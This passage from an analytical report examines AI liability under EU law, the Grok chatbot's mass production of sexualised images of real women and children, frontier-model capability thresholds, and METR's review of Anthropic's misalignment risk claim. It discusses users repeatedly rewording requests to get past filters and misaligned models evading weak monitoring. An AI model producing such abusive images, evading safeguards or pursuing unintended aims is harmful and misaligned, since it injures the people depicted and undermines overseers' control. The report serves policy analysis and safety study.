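Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and there were no reports of a final version by early December. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* describes an objection from sixteen commercial arbitration institutions, which warned that the draft could put duties on the wrong parties because one body may administer a case while another decides it.

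The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build on them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a language model. A model provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations. These duties do not depend on the model having a narrow intended purpose.

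Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 3 defines these as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact because of the models' reach or their foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health and security. This assessment is based on capability, whereas Article 9 is based on purpose. The provider must consider what the model could do at large scale, whether or not it intends that use.

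The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that providers must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

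Under Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a provider must say who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment makes it harder for each department to assume that another is dealing with a hazard, but it does not divide responsibility between the company and its users.

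Neither the duties for high-risk systems nor those for models with systemic risk fit ordinary overreliance on a chatbot very well. A patient who delays treatment because of a wrong answer may be using a system that is not high-risk, and one patient's illness is not a systemic risk. The model provider's systemic-risk duties would cover such errors only if they were widespread and specific to the most advanced models.

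Many recruitment tools will contain another company's language model, which divides responsibility further. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, companies that fine-tune a model, companies that integrate it into a product, and deployers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Such an agreement could help car makers that install a language model they cannot inspect.

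### Narrowing the stated purpose

One criticism of the Act is that a provider can reduce its duties by describing its product narrowly. The usual reply is that a narrow description does not reduce these duties, because the provider must also consider foreseeable misuse.

The reply works only for a system that is already high-risk. The seller of the recruitment tool must still evaluate the risk that hotels will use it to hire cleaners, even if the seller says the tool is only for office jobs. But some companies avoid the high-risk category altogether. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose is among the uses listed there. Otherwise, Article 9 does not apply, so the company has no duty under it to evaluate any misuse.

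A company could therefore sell the same software as a document sorter and consistently exclude recruitment from its intended uses. A customer who used it to choose staff would become the provider under Article 25, and the seller would not have to hand over its documentation. The rule is fair to sellers outside the recruitment market, since otherwise every maker of spreadsheet software would have to assess the risks of its use in hiring. But it can leave a small employer responsible for software that only the seller understands.

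Several things make the strategy less attractive. The exclusion has to be consistent in all the company's materials, so the company gives up advertising to employers. National authorities supervise its classification. Under the draft guidelines, dividing one high-risk function among several programs does not avoid the high-risk classification, because authorities would assess the combination as a single system. Having a person make the final decision does not avoid it either, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

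The 2026 amendments may have given providers more control over how their systems in regulated products are classified. A system has a safety function only if its provider gives it the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience or efficiency don't qualify. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to call a feature a convenience, even if customers come to rely on it for their safety, as some drivers did with Autopilot.

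### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, so late technical standards alone will not postpone them again. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

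A high-risk system that is already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The seller of the recruitment tool could therefore avoid the duties for a time by selling it before December 2027 and leaving its design unchanged. That would be difficult for most AI companies, which revise their products often, but the rule gives a company a small incentive not to fix a known weakness.

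Until then, the hotel chain has a lighter duty towards the manager who follows rankings blindly. The Act already requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but lawmakers relaxed the rule because they considered it a burden, especially for small companies.

Late standards were one reason for the postponement. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including the one on risk management,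 which is meant to give technical detail to Article 9. Without it, providers have to decide for themselves which misuse is foreseeable and how much residual risk is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice does not create a presumption of compliance.

### The new Product Liability Directive

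Directive 2024/2853 provides for compensation to injured people, which the AI Act does not. The directive replaces a product liability law from 1985, and EU countries must bring their own laws into line with it by 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. An applicant who misses out on a job because of a bad ranking has suffered none of these and would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

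The Directive expressly treats software as a product, so European courts will not have to repeat all of the American argument over whether chatbots are products. But according to its recitals, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old law, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. A chatbot company might compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. An injured user could reply that the software, unlike a newspaper, produces the words it delivers, and that a tendency to produce dangerous ones is a defect in it.

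A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, among other circumstances. According to the recitals, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Also under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore could not defeat a claim by showing that its terms prohibited the use or that the product displayed a disclaimer on screen.

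A court may still reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if a defect and the injured person's own fault both caused the damage. But a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The people the Tesla hit in the Key Largo case had not misused anything, so under these rules and on the same findings, the company would have owed them all of the compensation instead of a third. It could then have tried to recover part of the money from the driver under national law. If the driver had been injured and sued, his inattention could have reduced his claim.

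Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict it. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether anyone knew how to remove it, so it would help little with a well-known limit such as hallucination. The manufacturer would have to argue instead that people are not entitled to expect a chatbot free of such errors.

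The Directive also gives the AI Act some force in private lawsuits. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A provider that never evaluated an obvious misuse under Article 9 could face that presumption, but only once the high-risk duties apply to its system.

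## Deliberate abuse: Grok's sexualised images and frontier safety frameworks

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, so a carmaker that follows it does not have to plan for a driver who wants to run somebody over. By contrast, companies that develop the most capable AI models build their risk assessments largely around people who want to cause harm. A general-purpose model can help with almost any project, including a crime, and its developer can often foresee that crime.

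Abuse needs a different analysis because the user wants the outcome that the developer is trying to prevent. Warnings don't stop such a user, and average failure rates are misleading. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests. Somebody who makes one by accident has a 1% chance of getting through, but somebody who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Better performance can also make abuse more harmful, since an image editor that produces more realistic pictures also produces more convincing fakes.

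### What users did with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X at the time. It has a public account on X, where users can ask it questions or have it alter images. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, describes how users began flooding the account in late December 2025 with requests to alter photos of real women and children. Users asked Grok to remove clothes, add bikinis or put people in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

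Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the following nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Three groups estimated how many of its images were sexualised: the Times journalists; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse; and the research organisation AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

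| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from late December to early January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
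| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, in a report dated 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

All three used AI models to classify at least some of the images, and Times journalists checked a selection by hand. Multiplying the two AI Forensics percentages gives 43%, which is close to the Times figure even though the samples and definitions differ.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. With a sample that large, chance alone would move the three-million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more. CCDH counted swimwear and did not assess whether people had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the total may include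 pictures that adults requested of themselves.

The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an image adds further error. Such images were common even at the low end of that range, which matters when deciding whether xAI should have foreseen them.

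### From blaming users to changing Grok

Musk first emphasised users' responsibility. According to BestMediaInfo's *Grok users creating illegal content will face consequences, says Musk* (2026), one X user wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded such content. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that new terms of service, in force from 15 January, also made users responsible for the AI content they created.

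Musk was right that the users had done wrong, and X suspended some of them. But Grok, unlike a pen, let users make a convincing nude of a colleague from one sentence, without the talent and time that drawing one takes. Grok's account also published the result. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* similarly rejects the idea that Grok was a neutral tool for which only users were responsible.

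By 14 January, Musk was giving a different explanation. According to Lawfare, he said he knew of no naked images of minors, blamed "adversarial hacking" and promised to fix any bug immediately. Hacking would be deliberate abuse by people who had defeated a safeguard, and a bug would be a fault. Neither fits the ordinary requests that the Times journalists describe. The closest engineering term is probably "insufficiency of specification", because Grok edited photos as intended but xAI had not adequately specified when it should refuse.

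Musk's own picture makes it harder to call the abuse a clear violation of Grok's intended use. Under the European guidance on standards, a maker's advertising helps to define what a product is for, and the company's owner had just shown that Grok could put a real person in a bikini. His picture differed from the abusive ones in that the person in it had consented, but Grok usually had no information about consent.

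On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said the account would no longer create images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website continued to produce sexual content in private.

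xAI applied ISO's order of protective measures in reverse. It started with rules and threats, then restricted who could use the feature, and only then changed what the feature would do. Requiring payment may deter some abusers by making them easier to identify, but it leaves the dangerous function available to anyone willing to pay. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, argues that safeguards have to be part of the design from the start. The speed of the later changes suggests that xAI could have made at least some of them before the surge.

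The changes were also incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Missing information therefore cannot explain the failure in those tests.

### What British and EU regulators have done

Regulators in Britain and the EU have focused on what X did to prevent the abuse. By early December 2026, neither had announced a decision.

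| Authority and law | Main question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content? | Open since January, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Open since January, with no reported decision |

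Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It welcomed X's new restrictions but continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong. In February, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) set out the limits of the Act's coverage of chatbots. Ofcom could therefore examine Grok as part of X more easily than the standalone app, although the app did much the same thing.

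Ofcom then announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled. In October, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including complaints about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X had fixed a weakness, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let unverified accounts see pornography in certain circumstances. Ofcom made no finding on the duties to children that it set aside. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

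The European Commission's questions come closer to a hazard analysis. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of gender-based violence and illegal content from Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that could critically change the platform's risks.

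Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered the risk managed. Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If Vergnolle is right about the risk reports, X failed at the first stage of hazard analysis, which is to list the hazard. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok, but the Commission has yet to decide.

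### Is predictable abuse just foreseeable misuse?

The abuse of Grok was foreseeable misuse if predictability is the only test. ISO's definition for machinery includes no condition about the user's motives. Websites that digitally undressed people in photos existed long before Grok offered the function. Conger and colleagues note that one large forum for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. A developer that gave the same ability to everyone on a social network could expect some of them to abuse it.

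EU lawmakers adopted much of this reasoning in a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system for that purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification.

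Whether a provider breaks the rule depends partly on what it could foresee, but a deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A deployer who produces an intimate image by accident has not broken the rule, even if the provider's safeguards were poor. The AI Act does not count private individuals as deployers, so most of the people who prompted Grok would have to answer under criminal law instead.

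The ban excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible, so many of the bikini images in the estimates would probably have been legal under it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions one such image, of Sweden's deputy prime minister. It also reports a think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act.

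Abuse is still worth keeping separate from honest misuse because the two need different tests as well as different measures. A carmaker can observe how ordinary drivers misuse a system, but an AI developer has to hire people to attack its safeguards, and has to keep doing so because attackers learn. An estimate based on last year's abuse may be useless once somebody publishes a new way around the safeguards.

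Blame is another reason to separate deliberate abuse from mistaken reliance. Most people would judge a lawyer who trusted an invented citation less harshly than a man who used Grok to humiliate a former partner. Calling both "misuse" could make the abuse look like carelessness. It could also make developers answerable for crimes they had no reasonable way to prevent, an argument OpenAI has raised in the suits over violence by ChatGPT users. Safeguards against abuse also restrict honest users, such as a clothes shop that wants to show customers how a swimsuit would look on them.

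These reasons concern which measures to choose and whom to punish. They do not show that a developer may leave predictable abuse out of its analysis, as a carmaker can under ISO 21448. Whether a developer may do so seems to depend on how easily people can commit the abuse, how common it is likely to be, how much harm it does and what the developer could do about it. All four gave xAI reason to act before December 2025. A developer has a much better excuse for leaving out abuse that takes rare expertise or that nobody had thought of.

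### Capability thresholds

Grok could already edit photos well enough to do harm, so its safeguards were the only protection against abuse. For more dangerous projects, such as building a biological weapon, developers have often been able to argue that their models are not good enough to help much. Developers of the most advanced models use frontier safety frameworks to set out how long they may rely on that argument. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits the developer to particular precautions once a model reaches it.

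Below a capability threshold, the main safety argument is that the model is too limited to give much help even to a determined abuser who faces no safeguards. OpenAI's 1E rating for the weapons hazard of Codex depended on the same reasoning. Above the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. These can include training the model to refuse, using separate software to screen conversations, restricting who may use certain functions, closing abusers' accounts and protecting the model from theft.

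As a model becomes more capable, its safeguards have to stop a larger share of misuse to keep the risk the same. Suppose that 200 people a year ask a model for help with a seriously harmful project. Without safeguards, a model that could supply the decisive help in 0.1% of cases would do so about once in five years, and a successor that could supply it in 20% of cases would do so 40 times a year. To bring the successor back to once in five years, safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of those cases.

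The frameworks focus on catastrophes, so they can leave out the kind of harm done with Grok. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers of the most capable models to consider four risks, which include weapons and cyberattacks but not sexual images. A developer could therefore pass every test for catastrophic risk and still release a product that lets ordinary users harm thousands of people in a week.

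Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons for its Claude models. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

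A model between the two thresholds needs two safety arguments. Anthropic can still argue that the model is too weak to help with novel weapons, but for known weapons it has to rely on its safeguards because it can no longer make that argument. The same refusals and filters may reduce both risks, but a serious gap in them would matter more for known weapons, where Anthropic cannot also rely on the model's limits.

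A developer may also not know which side of a threshold a model is on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that they were necessary (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). This puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model is harmless, which seems right because wrongly assuming a model is safe could do far more harm than applying safeguards it doesn't need.

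The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. This is a serious concern for thresholds in general, which work best when capability rises gradually and developers have time to prepare as models approach them. If one model is well below the threshold and the next is well above it, the developer may discover the problem only when it has a finished model and strong commercial reasons to release it.

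### The trial with 153 novices

Written tests can measure a model's knowledge of biology, but they cannot show whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either language models or ordinary internet resources for a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

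About four participants (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks with the models and about five (6.6%) without them, which was not a significant difference. Similarly, in the medical chatbot experiment, people with chatbots did no better than people with search engines. In both cases, access to a model's knowledge did not help users perform better, which was a hazard for patients but here protects other people from misuse.

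The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because so few people in either group finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the share who finished, from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

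The trial supports the narrow conclusion that models available in mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. It also shows that high scores on written tests can overstate practical help, which may well remain true of later models. It cannot show how much a late-2026 model would help, or what a trained biologist or a novice with a year to practise could do with one. The models were already more than six months old when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and a developer that cited the trial in support of a new model would be using evidence about a different product.

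### METR's review and why the argument expires

Capability limits also support claims about the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A sufficiently capable misaligned model might do great damage without anyone asking it to. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

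METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

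METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but that agreement was fragile because the low risk was due to the models' limited capability, which Anthropic is working every day to increase. Good safeguards might have kept the risk low as the models improved, at least for a while. The judgment also applied to July, and by November Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos 5.2.

The limits can weaken even without a new model, because users find better ways to instruct an existing one and other companies connect it to tools its developer never tested. A developer can test more often, but tests take time, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that a reassuring result may be unreliable.

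A long record without accidents is also weak evidence that safeguards work, because poor safeguards can go unnoticed while a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A developer that expects its models to outgrow this limit therefore has to test its safeguards deliberately, under attack and against its most capable model, while a failure is still harmless.
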